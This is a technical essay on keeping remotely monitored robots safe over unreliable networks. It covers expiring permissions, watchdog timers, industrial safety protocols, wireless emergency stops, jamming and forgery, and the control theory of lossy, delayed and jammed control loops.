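Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor issues a permission every 50 ms, each lasting 240 ms, and their clocks agree to within 1 ms. If the robot is moving at 2 m/s and its brakes take 50 ms to respond, it stops within about 1.3 s after the monitor issues its last permission, having travelled at most about 1.6 m. The monitor can therefore unlock the gate 1.3 s after issuing that permission, without receiving any message from the robot.

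This doesn't contradict the two generals result. The monitor still can't confirm that the robot is *moving*, because the network may have lost the latest permissions. The only remaining mismatch is that the robot may be standing still while the monitor lists it as working, which wastes time but doesn't cause the robot to hit anyone.

The permission also repairs the lookahead from the previous section, which had no finite value when messages could take arbitrarily long. A monitor that approves the policy on the basis of an observation of age *u* now has to look ahead only

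*H* = *u* + *L* + *ε* + Δ,

where Δ is the longest the fallback controller can take to act for the first time. The monitor can enforce a limit on *u* by refusing to issue a permission on the strength of an older picture. With *u* and Δ both at 50 ms, *H* is about 0.34 s and the robot needs 1.7 m of clear floor. The earlier example needed 1.6 m, but it had to assume that no message ever took longer than 50 ms in either direction.

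For this to work, the monitor must send each permission only after checking a fresh picture and finding no danger. Many programs use a separate process to send a *heartbeat*, a short message at regular intervals that shows the sender and the link are working. Such a heartbeat can't serve as permission, because if the image checker freezes while the separate process keeps running, the robot still receives heartbeats.

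Making the heartbeat itself the permission also deals with a case like Negri's, because there is then no separate stop message to lose. A *watchdog timer*, which triggers the fallback controller if no valid heartbeat arrives in time, won't trip if interference destroys a single stop message but spares the heartbeats around it.

The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive already requires a wirelessly controlled machine to stop automatically when it doesn't receive correct signals, according to a report by VTT, a Finnish research institute. The directive sets no time limit, but a European standard for cranes allows 500 ms before the stop begins. VTT suggests starting with that figure for autonomous mobile machines when nothing better is known. The warehouse robot would travel a metre in that time before braking.

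### Why the lifetime has to start at issue

A simple watchdog restarts its countdown whenever a heartbeat arrives. It is easy to build because the robot needs only its own clock, but it gives the wrong guarantee on a network that stores messages.

Suppose the link stalls for three seconds while the monitor keeps issuing permissions, and 60 of them pile up in a buffer. The robot stops. A worker then steps into the aisle, and the monitor stops issuing permissions. The link recovers and delivers the stored permissions one every 50 ms. If the robot times each permission from receipt and can restart automatically, it would drive for three seconds, or 6 m at full speed, on permissions issued before the worker appeared. If it times them from issue, any permission more than 240 ms old has expired by the time it arrives.

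Sequence numbers alone don't solve this, because the robot hasn't received any of the stored heartbeats before and they arrive in the right order. The robot also needs a way to check each heartbeat's age.

One way is to synchronise the monitor's and robot's clocks and write an expiry time into each permission. The bound then depends on how closely the clocks agree. If the robot's clock falls two seconds behind, each permission lasts two seconds too long. The robot should therefore stop when it can no longer verify that the clocks are synchronised.

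The other way is for the robot to request each permission with a new number, start its timer when it sends the request, and accept only a reply with the same number. The monitor can't have issued the permission before the robot sent the request, so this timer runs out no later than one started when the permission was issued. The two clocks need to run at nearly the same rate, but they don't have to show the same time. A clock that runs slow by one part in 10,000 adds 24 microseconds to a 240 ms permission. The drawback is that the round trip uses up part of the permission's lifetime. With a 100 ms round trip, a 240 ms permission has only 140 ms left when it arrives.

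*T-LEASE* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that the issuer must treat a lease as valid for the whole time that the holder does. In the warehouse, the gate must stay locked for as long as the robot might still treat its lease as valid and move. If the robot counts its lease from the moment the message arrives, the rule is broken whenever the network is slow.

### What has to work on the robot

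The bound replaces assumptions about the network with assumptions about hardware on the robot. The hardware assumptions are easier to test, but each part of that hardware has to work even when the onboard policy and its computer fail.

The timer needs its own clock and should run on a separate circuit. Trach and colleagues describe how an attacker who controls a computer's operating system can slow its clock or set it back, so that a program never detects that its lease has ended. A fault could have the same effect, and a clock running at half speed would stretch a 240 ms timeout to 480 ms.

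They also describe a gap between checking a lease and acting on it. A robot's software might read the permission, find it valid, and then lose the processor to another program for 300 ms before it sends the motor command. Their remedy uses a feature of certain Intel processors that cancels the action if anything interrupts the program after the check. On a robot, it is simpler to put the check beside the motor. The drive then produces torque only while the timer holds an enabling signal on, so a frozen program can't delay the stop.

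Cutting torque may not stop the robot, and VTT points out that a mobile machine without brakes can roll downhill. Brakes that need power to stay open will close when the power fails. If the robot halts with its motors still powered, sensors have to check that it stays still. In the monitored stop VTT describes, the system cuts the power if the robot moves again.

The policy must not be able to bypass the cut-off by extending the permission, resetting the timer or driving the motors through a second connection left in for maintenance. This matters with a learned policy even if nobody suspects it of misbehaving. Engineers can't list in advance everything it might output, but they can check that none of its outputs reaches the timer.

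### The price in false stops

Every lost or late permission brings the robot closer to stopping for no reason. With a permission every 50 ms and a lifetime of 240 ms, the robot stops after four consecutive misses. There are 1,728,000 heartbeats in a day. If the network loses each one independently with probability 1%, the chance that a given heartbeat begins a run of four misses is about 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. The expected number of false stops is

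1,728,000 × 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.017 per robot per day.

A single robot would stop falsely about once in two months, and a fleet of 1,000 would have 17 false stops a day.

Now suppose the network has one gap of 300 ms every hour. Each gap blocks six heartbeats in a row, so the robot stops 24 times a day, and the fleet 24,000 times. Only six of the 72,000 heartbeats sent each hour are lost, or 0.008%, yet the gaps cause 1,400 times as many stops as the independent losses of 1%.

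The table shows the effect of changing the number of misses the robot tolerates. The last column adds the hourly gap to the 1% background loss.

| Misses before stopping | Lifetime | Travel during lifetime, at 2 m/s | False stops per robot per day, independent loss | With one 300 ms gap an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 190 ms | 0.38 m | 1.7 | 26 |
| 4 | 240 ms | 0.48 m | 0.017 | 24 |
| 5 | 290 ms | 0.58 m | 0.00017 | 24 |
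| 8 | 440 ms | 0.88 m | almost none | 0.007 |

Tolerating a fifth miss cuts the stops caused by independent losses a hundredfold but does not reduce those caused by gaps. Preventing those requires a lifetime longer than the gap, which here adds 0.4 m of travel compared with the four-miss setting. That is probably acceptable in a warehouse. For a car at 50 km/h, the same increase in lifetime adds 2.8 m, and the multi-second delays that researchers have measured on public 5G would require lifetimes far too long for a car near pedestrians.

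*A computer scientist looks at game theory* says that the probability of losing a message is often hard to characterise, and gives congestion as one reason that messages fail to arrive. Congestion tends to affect consecutive messages together, so the figure that assumes independent losses is a best case. An engineer choosing a lifetime needs a record of how long the gaps between messages last.

Some radios break up runs of losses by changing frequency. The short-range link in Beuster and colleagues' Hamburg production cell divides each 5 ms cycle into three parts and changes frequency between them. The frequencies are far enough apart that a fade on one usually doesn't affect the next. This helps against reflections and narrowband interference, but not when a robot drives behind a steel rack that blocks the whole band.

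Wired factory systems use similar settings. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Entering safety parameters*, an instruction page from a maker of industrial drives, calls for a watchdog time of at least three safety-program cycles, typically 150 ms or more. If a robot on a radio link with 1% loss used this setting and stopped after three missed messages in a row, it would stop falsely nearly twice a day.

How much each stop disrupts work depends mostly on the rule for restarting. If the robot may resume as soon as a new permission arrives, a 300 ms gap makes it brake for about 0.13 s and slow by roughly a quarter of a metre per second, which a bystander might not notice. If a person has to confirm every restart, the fleet needs 24,000 confirmations a day. Safety engineers prefer confirmation because a worker may have walked up to the halted robot, assuming it was off. It is probably better to let the robot resume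 on its own if permission returns before it has come to rest, and to require a person's confirmation once it has stopped.

False stops can also lead people to disable the safeguard. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016), from the trade body for two widely used industrial networks, warns that nuisance trips may tempt production staff to manipulate or remove safety functions. Pilots might likewise have switched off Auto GCAS after one false pull-up.

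### Checking every message at the two ends

Factories have sent safety signals over shared networks for more than two decades. Engineers treat the network as a *black channel*, which means they don't certify its switches, cables or radios. Instead, a safety layer at each end checks every message. This approach suits a robot on public 5G, where nobody could certify all the equipment.

Edition 4.1 of standard 61784-3 from IEC (2024), the international body for electrical standards, lists eight ways a message can go wrong. The table groups them by their effect on the warehouse robot.

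| Error | What could happen | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, excessive delay | The robot drives on without a current permission | Time limit at the receiver |
| Repetition, wrong order | An old permission passes for a new one | Sequence number or time stamp |
| Wrong address, insertion | The robot obeys a permission meant for another robot | Identity code for the connection |
| Masquerade | An ordinary data message passes for a permission | Identity code, separate checksum for safety messages |
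| Corruption | "Slow" turns into "go" | Checksum |

In PROFIsafe, one of the protocols under this standard, each device has a watchdog that restarts only when a message arrives with the next number in the sequence. The receiver sends the number back, so the sender also learns whether messages are getting through. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International explains that the designers chose a 32-bit number because some switches store messages, and that a single alternating bit would otherwise have been enough to tell a new message from the last one.

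Both ends generate the same pseudorandom sequence of numbers from a code that identifies their connection. They include the current number when they calculate a message's checksum, but never send the number itself. A message that is corrupt, out of date or meant for another device produces the wrong checksum, and the receiver rejects it. After an error, the receiver replaces the data with zeros, which for most machines means "switch off".

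Doebbert, Beuster and colleagues (2022), in *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G*, set out the standard's formulas for errors that slip past the checks. For out-of-date messages, the rate is

2⁻ⁿ × *w* × *R* × *P*,

where *n* is the number of bits in the sequence number or time stamp, *w* is how many values the receiver will accept, *R* is the rate at which old messages turn up, and *P* is the chance that any further checks also miss the error. Suppose ten old messages surface every hour, the receiver accepts one value, and there are no further checks (*P* = 1). A five-bit counter has 32 values and would let an old message through about every three hours. With 32 bits, it would take about 49,000 years.

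Similar formulas cover the other errors, and the combined error rate has to stay within a limit. At safety integrity level 3, the second strictest of four levels, a whole safety function must fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. The standard recommends that communication account for no more than 1% of that rate, or one undetected error in a billion hours. For a fleet of 1,000 robots running continuously, that is one undetected error in about 114 years.

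The budget covers only errors that the receiver fails to detect. When the receiver rejects a message or receives nothing, the robot stops, which counts as a success in the calculation. A protocol can therefore meet level 3 on a terrible network while the robot hardly moves. A vendor's certificate for the protocol is good evidence that false permissions are rare, but it doesn't show how often the robot will stop unnecessarily.

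### Emergency stops without a cable

A wireless stop button has the same problem as the remote monitor. If it transmits only when somebody presses it, the machine receives no signal whether the battery is flat or the factory is safe. The button therefore has to keep sending messages while nobody is pressing it, and the machine has to stop when those messages cease.

A related device is the enable button, which works like an expiring permission because the machine can move only while a worker holds the button down. Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg is developing wireless versions of both that are meant to meet safety integrity level 3.

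Carrying the button between work cells makes this harder because each cell has its own radio base station. Doebbert and colleagues let the button connect to only one cell at a time, so it must disconnect from one before joining another. If someone accidentally enters a cell without connecting the button, the cell has to go into a safe state.

In *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024), Beuster, Cammin and colleagues measured how long the button is out of contact during a handover between base stations. They connected two base stations and one device by cable, simulated distance with an adjustable attenuator, and ran 300 handovers at each setting. At the weakest signal they considered usable, 99% of handovers took less than 0.95 s. A few, at moderate signal strengths, took up to about 2.6 s. The safety checks added only about 25 ms, so nearly all the delay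 came from making the radio connection.

A machine that tolerates 240 ms of silence would stop at each of these handovers. Tolerating 2.6 s would prevent that, but the warehouse robot would then travel more than 5 m before braking. Beuster and colleagues suggest switching cells at a safe moment or in a safe area, or giving the button two radios so that it can join the new cell before leaving the old one. The second radio seems better for moving robots because it removes the silence rather than only controlling when or where it happens.

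According to VTT, the rules don't allow a wireless button to be a machine's only means of emergency stop, and the design must prevent people from confusing an active button with an inactive one. A worker who mistakenly presses the button for a neighbouring cell loses seconds in which a fixed button might have helped.

### When stopping is itself the hazard

A legged robot that freezes in mid-stride falls, as does a drone that cuts its motors, and a car that stops in a motorway lane risks being hit from behind. Even in a warehouse, Negri's hazard analysis lists a robot that can't move among the conditions that could lead to injury. A halted robot can also block a fire exit.

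When a permission ends, the fallback controller should start, but the fallback need not be a halt. A drone can land, a legged robot can crouch, and a car can keep steering while it slows and looks for a place to pull over. PROFIsafe supports this with a command that puts a device into a safe state other than "off", for equipment such as a burner's fan, which has to keep running. The bound on when the fallback begins doesn't change. Whether the robot is then safe depends on the fallback, and rules for drones that lose their link and experience with stranded robotaxis show how hard it can be to find a safe one.

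This means the robot needs more than a timer and a brake. VTT gives the example of large mobile machines whose steering fails. At low speed the machine can stop, but at high speed it may hit something first, so the relevant standard requires a second steering system on earth-moving machines that can exceed 20 km/h. VTT concludes that one communication channel is probably not enough for machines that need continuous control, such as for balance or cooling. A second channel can fail at the same time as the first, so a robot that must keep balancing needs its balance controller on board.

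The monitor can also avoid granting permissions that could lapse where stopping is unsafe. If a robot needs four seconds to cross a junction, a series of 240 ms permissions may run out halfway. The robot could instead reserve the junction before entering and, if the monitor falls silent, finish crossing before it stops. VTT describes a similar scheme for automated machines that share an area: a machine enters only with permission, and no other machine or person may enter until it leaves. The monitor can't stop the robot during those four seconds, so the robot has to use its own sensors to detect anyone who breaks the rule.

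If a thousand robots depend on one monitor and it crashes, they all start their fallbacks within a quarter of a second of one another. Each stop may be safe on its own, but a thousand parked robots can block every route the repair crew would use. A second monitor helps only if it keeps working when the first one fails and has the authority to issue permissions. But unless the two monitors coordinate, a robot may keep moving on the second monitor's permissions after the first has withheld its own.

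### Jamming and forgery

Anyone who can jam the radio signal can stop a robot that needs permission to move. Jamming it for 0.3 s in every hour, less than 0.01% of the time, would cause the 24 stops a day calculated above.

A robot that kept moving until it received a stop order would be worse, though, because the same transmitter could block the order, and nobody might notice until somebody needed the robot to stop. With expiring permissions, jamming stops the robot, which reduces productivity but not safety, and the operator will notice. VTT makes the same distinction for faults. It treats a poor link as a productivity problem when the machine can stop safely, and as a safety problem only when stopping is hazardous. Jamming a car on a motorway is therefore still a safety problem, since the attacker can choose where the fallback begins.

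Changing frequency and adding a second network make jamming harder. A link's published reliability is a poor guide to how it will perform under jamming. Doebbert and colleagues quote a failure probability of one in a billion for their short-range radio, but only if the signal is strong enough and nothing interferes, and a jammer breaks the second condition. Control engineers have also studied whether a remote controller can keep a machine stable under jamming, but a robot with a local fallback can stop without remote control.

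Forgery is more dangerous, because a forged permission can keep the robot moving after the monitor has tried to stop it. The checksums in the industrial protocols catch accidental errors but don't prevent forgery, since anyone who knows the formula can calculate a correct checksum for a false message. PROFIsafe networks therefore have to sit inside protected zones behind firewalls and encrypted connections.

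The roaming stop button adds a *message authentication code*, a kind of checksum that requires a secret key. An attacker without the key can only guess the code, and each guess at a 32-bit code has about a one in four billion chance of being right. The code must cover the sequence number or expiry time as well as the permission. Otherwise an attacker could record a valid permission and replay it after the monitor falls silent.

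It also matters where the robot keeps the key, because with this kind of code, anyone who can check a message can also create one. If the key is on the onboard policy's computer, anyone who breaks into that computer can issue the robot permissions that never expire. The key should therefore be stored with the timer, on the other side of the cut-off from that computer. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the robot holds only a public key, which can verify permissions but not create them. However, checking a signature takes more computation.

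The monitor should authenticate stop orders too. A jammer could stop the robot even with authentication, but it has to be near the robot. Without authentication, someone on another continent might be able to send a false stop to a whole fleet over the internet.

Authentication can't protect against an attacker who takes over the monitor, because the robot will accept the monitor's unsafe permissions as genuine. Only the robot's own sensors and limits on speed and force can then prevent harm.

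## How much delay and packet loss a remote control loop can bear

An expiring permission can stop a robot that receives no further messages, but it can't steer one. During a takeover, how much message loss and delay the remote controller can tolerate depends mostly on what the robot does when no command arrives. A stationary wheeled robot stays where it is, but a robot balancing on two wheels starts to fall, and it falls faster the further it leans.

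Control engineers call the machine being controlled the *plant*. A plant is unstable if small errors grow when nothing corrects them, and a controller stabilises it by keeping the errors bounded.

### Lost commands

The simplest model of an unstable plant is

*x*(*k*+1) = *a*·*x*(*k*) + *u*(*k*),

where *x*(*k*) is the error at step *k*, such as the robot's lean from upright, and *u*(*k*) is the correction. Without a correction, the error grows by a factor of *a* at each step.

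Suppose the network loses each command independently with probability *p*, and the robot treats a lost command as zero. The best command is *u* = −*a*·*x*, which cancels the error completely if it arrives. The next error is then zero with probability 1 − *p* and *a*·*x* with probability *p*, so the average squared error changes by a fixed factor:

E[*x*(*k*+1)²] = *p*·*a*²·E[*x*(*k*)²].

The average squared error shrinks if *p*·*a*² < 1. No other command does better, because it would leave some error if it arrived and have no effect if it was lost. If the robot also receives small random knocks with variance *σ*², the average squared error settles at *σ*²/(1 − *p*·*a*²) under the same condition. Engineers call a system *mean-square stable* when its average squared error stays bounded.

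With *a* = 1.2, the loop is stable in this sense as long as the network loses fewer than 69% of commands. With *a* = 2, the limit is 25%.

Stability can also be judged by powers of the error other than the square. Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, derive a condition for any power *η*, which for lost commands becomes *p*·*a*^*η* < 1. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give an example with *a* = 1.5 and half of all messages lost. The average size of the error stays bounded because 0.5 × 1.5 is 0.75, but the average square grows without bound because 0.5 × 1.5² is 1.125. For any unstable plant and any loss rate above zero, some power is high enough to fail the test, because very large errors, though rare, still happen often enough to keep that average growing.

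Sending commands more often helps because the error has less time to grow between them. If an error doubles every 100 ms, it grows by a factor *a* of 2 between commands sent every 100 ms and about 1.41 between commands sent every 50 ms, which raises the tolerable loss from 25% to 50%. This gain depends on messages being lost independently. A 300 ms outage blocks three messages at the slower rate and six at the faster one, but the error grows eightfold in both cases.

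### Late commands

Delay can destabilise even a plant whose errors don't grow by themselves. Suppose a remote controller keeps the warehouse robot in the middle of an aisle. When the robot is a distance *x* off centre, the controller orders it to move sideways at a speed of *k*·*x* towards the centre, where *k* is the gain. Engineers call this plant an integrator, because the position adds up all the past speeds. If the whole loop has a delay of *τ*, then

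d*x*/d*t* = −*k*·*x*(*t* − *τ*).

At the edge of stability, the robot swings from side to side forever without the swings growing or shrinking, so *x* = cos *ωt*. Putting this into the equation gives *ω* sin *ωt* = *k* cos(*ωt* − *ωτ*), which holds at all times when *ωτ* = π/2 and *ω* = *k*. The loop is therefore stable only if

*kτ* < π/2.

At the delay limit, each command arrives a quarter of an oscillation late. When the robot crosses the centre line, it is still carrying out the command calculated at its furthest point from the line, so it crosses at full speed.

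With a delay of half a second, about the median that researchers measured for remote driving over 5G in a parked car, *k* must stay below 3.1 per second. Just under that limit, the robot still weaves down the aisle for a long time. To avoid overshoot altogether, *kτ* must be at most 1/e, or about 0.37. The controller can then move a robot that is 10 cm off centre back at only about 7 cm/s. With the 120 ms loop delay that another team achieved on a private 5G network, it could move the robot back at about 31 cm/s.

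An unstable system tolerates less delay. No controller can respond to a disturbance until the delay has passed, however well it predicts. If errors double every 100 ms, the error from each disturbance grows 32-fold during a half-second delay, before the first correction arrives.

The time between updates also has a limit. The *maximum allowable transfer interval* is the longest gap between successful updates that still guarantees stability. In the aisle example, suppose there is no delay, but the robot holds each sideways speed until the next update, *h* seconds later. By then, its error has changed from *x* to (1 − *kh*)·*x*. If *h* is more than 2/*k*, the robot ends up on the other side of the centre, further away than it started. With a gain *k* of 2 per second, the limit is one second. The theorem in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2013) includes a similar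 requirement that the controller update its commands often enough, even on a perfect link.

### How little data control needs

Suppose the controller knows only that the error lies somewhere in an interval. One step later, that interval is *a* times as wide. A message of *R* bits can tell the controller which of 2ᴿ equal slices contains the error, so the uncertainty shrinks only if 2ᴿ is greater than *a*:

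*R* > log₂ *a* bits per step.

This is the *data-rate theorem*. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that if a plant has several unstable modes, meaning independent ways for errors to grow, the required rates add up. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) extends the result to a controller that doesn't know the plant's exact parameters. The required rate then also depends on how uncertain those parameters are.

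Sahai and Mitter give an example in which one bit per step is enough to keep an unstable plant's error bounded. The error grows by a factor of *a* = 1.5 at each step, and a disturbance shifts it by up to 0.5 in either direction. The sensor reports only whether the error is positive, and the controller subtracts 1.5 if it is and adds 1.5 if it isn't. An error between 0 and 2 grows to between 0 and 3, the disturbance can take it anywhere from −0.5 to 3.5, and the correction brings it back to between −2 and 2. Negative errors behave symmetrically, so an error that starts between −2 and 2 stays in that range.

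A plant with *a* = 2 and 20 updates a second needs just over 20 bits per second, far less than video uses. But to send so little data, the robot has to calculate its own error and send only the result. A monitor that receives only that result can't check whether the robot's estimate is right, and that check is one of the main reasons for having a monitor.

A high data rate also can't make up for unreliable delivery. In Sahai and Mitter's example, half the messages were lost, and the average squared error grew without bound even though each message could carry a number with unlimited precision. They propose a different measure, *anytime capacity*, the data rate a link can sustain while the chance that an old message is still wrong falls exponentially with time. That chance has to fall faster when the plant is more unstable.

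### Knowing which commands arrived

A controller that sends "move 20 cm left" may get no confirmation that the robot received the command. If an exact position report arrives at every step, this hardly matters, because the next report shows what the robot did. If reports are noisy or get lost, the controller has to estimate whether the robot moved. If the command has a 10% chance of being lost, it adds an uncertainty of 6 cm (one standard deviation) to the controller's estimate of the robot's position. A command to move 40 cm would add twice as much.

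Luca Schenato, Bruno Sinopoli and their co-authors compared control with and without acknowledgements in 2007. They called the two cases TCP-like and UDP-like, after the internet protocols that do and don't confirm delivery. With acknowledgements, the size of a command doesn't affect how accurately the controller can estimate the robot's state. Engineers can then design the estimator and the controller separately, a property called the *separation principle*. Without acknowledgements, larger commands make the estimate less accurate, which is a reason to keep commands small.

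*Optimal Control over Multiple Input Lossy Channels* (2019) proves that the expected penalty, which combines squared errors and control effort, is strictly higher without acknowledgements. The comparison assumes a perfect acknowledgement link and ignores the link's overhead. Real acknowledgements can get lost, but here a loss only increases the controller's uncertainty. The robot could instead include the sequence number of the last command it carried out in every position report, which adds little overhead.

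### Outages that someone chooses

The condition *p*·*a*² < 1 applies when losses are random, but a jammer can choose when to interfere. De Persis and Tesi therefore limit only the total length of outages, whatever their pattern. By any time *t*, the outages may add up to at most *κ* + *t*/*T*, where *κ* allows for long outages at the start and 1/*T* is the maximum long-run share of time without communication.

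The error shrinks while the link works and grows during outages. If it shrinks at a rate *λ* and grows at a rate *ρ*, it shrinks overall when

1/*T* < *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*).

The published theorem has the same form but more conservative constants. For example, if errors grow during outages as fast as the controller can shrink them when connected, outages have to take up less than half the time.

The number of outages matters as well as their length. A jammer that transmits for an instant each time the controller sends a message can block every message while hardly transmitting at all. Feng and Tesi (2017), in *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service*, therefore also limit how often outages start. Let Δ be the time between transmission attempts and *τ*_D the average time between the starts of outages. If the controller sits beside the motors and only sensor readings cross the network, it can keep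 the plant stable whenever

1/*T* + Δ/*τ*_D < 1.

The controller fills in missing readings by simulating the plant. At or above 1, some pattern of outages within the limits blocks every message, so no controller could do better.

Suppose the sensor sends a reading every 50 ms, outages take up 30% of the time, and a new one starts every 100 ms on average. The sum is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the plant stays stable. The limits also cap the longest time between successful messages, at

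Δ + (*κ* + *η*Δ)/(1 − 1/*T* − Δ/*τ*_D),

where *η* is the number of extra outages allowed in a burst. With *κ* = 0.2 s and *η* = 1, the cap is 1.3 s. That may be far too long in practice. If errors double every 100 ms, a knock at the start of the gap grows about 8,000-fold, yet the theorem still counts the plant as stable because the error remains finite.

A jammer can exceed these limits, but the robot can detect when the cap no longer holds because it will have gone more than 1.3 s without receiving a message. A watchdog timer set to 1.3 s or less can start the fallback controller.

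### Sending commands ahead of time

If the controller is remote, its commands cross the network too. In Feng and Tesi's design, the controller predicts how the system it controls will behave and sends a list of future commands in each message. The robot stores the list, follows it during an outage, and replaces it when a new message arrives. If the list runs out first, the robot keeps applying the last command.

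The error shrinks while the robot has stored commands and can grow once they run out. Let *G* be the longest gap between messages and *b* the time that the stored commands cover. With rates *ω*₁ for shrinking and *ω*₂ for growing, the shrinking wins if

*ω*₁·*b* > *ω*₂·(*G* − *b*).

If the error grows three times as fast as it shrinks, the stored commands have to cover three quarters of the 1.3 s gap, or just under a second. With longer lists of stored commands, the remote controller can tolerate nearly as much jamming as one beside the motors.

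In *Optimal Sequence-Based LQG Control over TCP-like Networks* (2012), Fischer, Hekler and colleagues found the best way to calculate such lists when delays and losses are random and the network acknowledges messages. They proved that the separation principle still holds, and their controller outperformed earlier list-sending controllers in simulations.

Commands stored on the robot to cover a network outage rely on a forecast made before the outage. A robot driving at 2 m/s travels two metres on one second of stored commands, and the forecast doesn't include a worker who steps out after the last message. Buffering can therefore make a remote controller steadier while making a remote monitor less effective. The robot's permission should still expire on schedule, even if the buffer has commands left. Ending every list with commands that bring the robot to rest would also help.

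### A pendulum balanced across an office

Baumann, Mager and colleagues (2019) tested remote control on real hardware in *Fast Feedback Control over Multi-hop Wireless Networks*. They spread 20 low-power radios over a 15 by 20 m area of an office building, so messages needed up to three hops to cross it. The controlled machines were carts on short tracks, each with a pole hinged on top. A cart has to keep moving underneath its pole to hold it upright.

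Two remote controllers balanced two real poles at once. Each loop took six hops, with an update every 45 ms and about 90 ms between a sensor reading and the resulting correction. The network flooded each message to all the radios, so no message depended on a particular route, and it lost no messages during the experiment. Timing varied by less than 25 microseconds. Each controller used a model to predict where the pole would be when its command arrived.

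The team then deliberately dropped messages, using two radios close together and an update every 20 ms. The pole stayed up even when each radio randomly discarded 75% of the messages it received. In the simple model, that loss rate is tolerable only if errors grow by less than 15% per step. Baumann and colleagues attribute this result partly to the short interval, since losing half the messages at 20 ms is roughly like receiving all of them at 40 ms. The controller also recovered from bursts of 40 lost messages in a row, or 0.8 s without control. The pole tipped faster and faster during each burst, and recovery then required full motor voltage and usually took one to two seconds.

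With no deliberate losses, the longest interval that worked was 50 ms. At 50 ms the cart moved 9.8 m in total, compared with 3.4 m at 20 ms, so the loop was stable but much less steady.

These results show that fast remote control can work over cheap radios. The team proved that the system is mean-square stable, but the proof assumes independent packet losses, small angles and unlimited motor force. The real motor had a 10-volt limit, and the track ended 25 cm from the centre on each side. The effect of a burst of losses also depended on the pole's state when the burst began, so surviving a few bursts doesn't show that the pole would survive every burst of that length.

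### Why a stable robot can still hit someone

Mean-square stability bounds the average squared error over all possible patterns of packet loss, but a worker beside the robot needs the error to stay within a fixed distance every time.

Suppose the last successful command leaves a small error, and the robot hits something if that error grows 50-fold. With *a* = 2, six losses in a row are enough. If losses are independent, the average number of messages until the first run of *n* losses is

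(*p*⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *p*).

The table applies this to a controller that sends 20 messages a second. It leaves out further disturbances, which would usually cause failure sooner.

| Growth per step, *a* | Loss rate, *p* | *p*·*a*² | Losses in a row needed | Average time until that happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 50% | 0.72 | 22 | 5 days |
| 1.2 | 10% | 0.14 | 22 | trillions of years |
| 2 | 10% | 0.40 | 6 | 15 hours |
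| 2 | 1% | 0.04 | 6 | 1,600 years |

All four loops are mean-square stable, yet one of them fails about every 15 hours. The loop in the last row looks safe enough for a single robot, but a fleet of 1,000 would see its first failure after about 19 months on average. That row's failure rate also holds only if packet losses are independent. The hourly 300 ms gap from the previous section blocks six messages in a row, so it would make this loop fail 24 times a day.

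Better coding can't keep an unstable plant's errors bounded over a link that loses messages independently of one another. *On the Semi-Decidability of Remote State Estimation and Stabilization* (Boche, Böck and Deppe, 2021) restates a theorem by Matveev and Savkin about links with a *zero-error capacity* of zero, which can't carry any information with complete certainty. Over such a link, disturbances to an unstable plant, however small, eventually add up to arbitrarily large errors. Links with independent losses belong to this class because, as Sahai and Mitter note, a long run of losses is always possible.

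The result changes if the number of losses in a row has a cap. *Bounded State Estimation over Finite-State Channels* (2020) shows that a controller can keep its estimate of an unstable plant within fixed bounds if the link has a high enough guaranteed error-free data rate, whatever else goes wrong. In the simple model, suppose that knocks are at most 1 cm per step and the link never loses more than four commands in a row. The error then never exceeds

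1 + *a* + *a*² + *a*³ + *a*⁴ cm,

which is 7.4 cm for *a* = 1.2 and 31 cm for *a* = 2.

A radio link can't guarantee a cap on consecutive lost commands, but a watchdog timer can enforce one by starting the fallback controller after four missed commands in a row. The fallback must then be able to recover from an error of 7.4 cm, or 31 cm for the faster plant. Without a cap, an engineer can only estimate the probability of failure per hour, and that estimate is only as accurate as the model of packet loss.

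### What a local stabilising controller changes

A robot that has to balance needs a balance controller on board anyway. That controller can run all the time, so the remote controller only has to set where the robot goes.

If a local controller stops the plant's errors from growing, *a* is at most 1 for the remote controller. The condition *p*·*a*² < 1 then holds for any loss rate below 100%, and the data-rate theorem no longer sets a minimum rate. *Stochastic Predictive Control under Intermittent Observations and Unreliable Actions* (2019) proves more generally that, for plants without growing modes, the average squared error stays bounded if sensor readings and commands each have some chance of arriving, even if the motors are weak.

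The difference between *a* = 1 and *a* slightly below 1 still matters for safety. At exactly 1, the robot doesn't correct its own position, so random knocks make it drift. With knocks of typically 1 cm per step, it would be about 10 cm off after 100 lost commands, and a long enough outage would take it past any boundary. If the local controller also pulls the robot back towards a set position, so that *a* = 0.9, knocks of at most 1 cm can never push it more than

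1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 cm

away. That bound holds even if no message ever arrives again.

Baumann and colleagues tested this division of labour with five carts, two real and three simulated. Each cart balanced its own pole using a local controller that updated every 10 ms, and the carts exchanged positions over the network every 50 ms to move together. If those messages had been lost, the carts would have moved out of step, but each could still have kept its pole upright.

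In the experiment, when the team held one cart 20 cm from the centre, the others moved towards that position and swung back and forth between it and the centre. The track ended only 5 cm further out. Local balancing doesn't make a remote instruction safe to follow, so the robot should also check that the position it is sent to is within bounds.

### The danger of switching back and forth

If the link keeps failing and recovering, the robot may alternate between remote and local control. Switching quickly between two controllers can make the robot unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, because a stable controller may increase an error before reducing it.

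Suppose the error has two parts, an offset and a tilt, measured in suitable units. At each step, controller A sets the tilt to zero and the offset to twice the previous tilt. Controller B sets the offset to zero and the tilt to twice the previous offset. Either controller alone brings both errors to zero in two steps. But if the robot starts with an offset of 1 and alternates between controllers, B produces a tilt of 2, A then produces an offset of 4, and the error keeps doubling.

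The remedy is a minimum *dwell time*, the time the robot must stay with one controller before switching again. In this example, two steps are enough. Often the robot only needs to meet the minimum on average, so it can make a few quick switches if longer stays make up for them.

For their pendulums, Baumann and colleagues calculated minimum average dwell times of 11.6 and 13 s in two of the operating modes. These minimums are conservative. In a test with a calculated minimum of 272 steps, the pole stayed up even when the system changed mode about every 25 communication rounds, but not when it changed faster.

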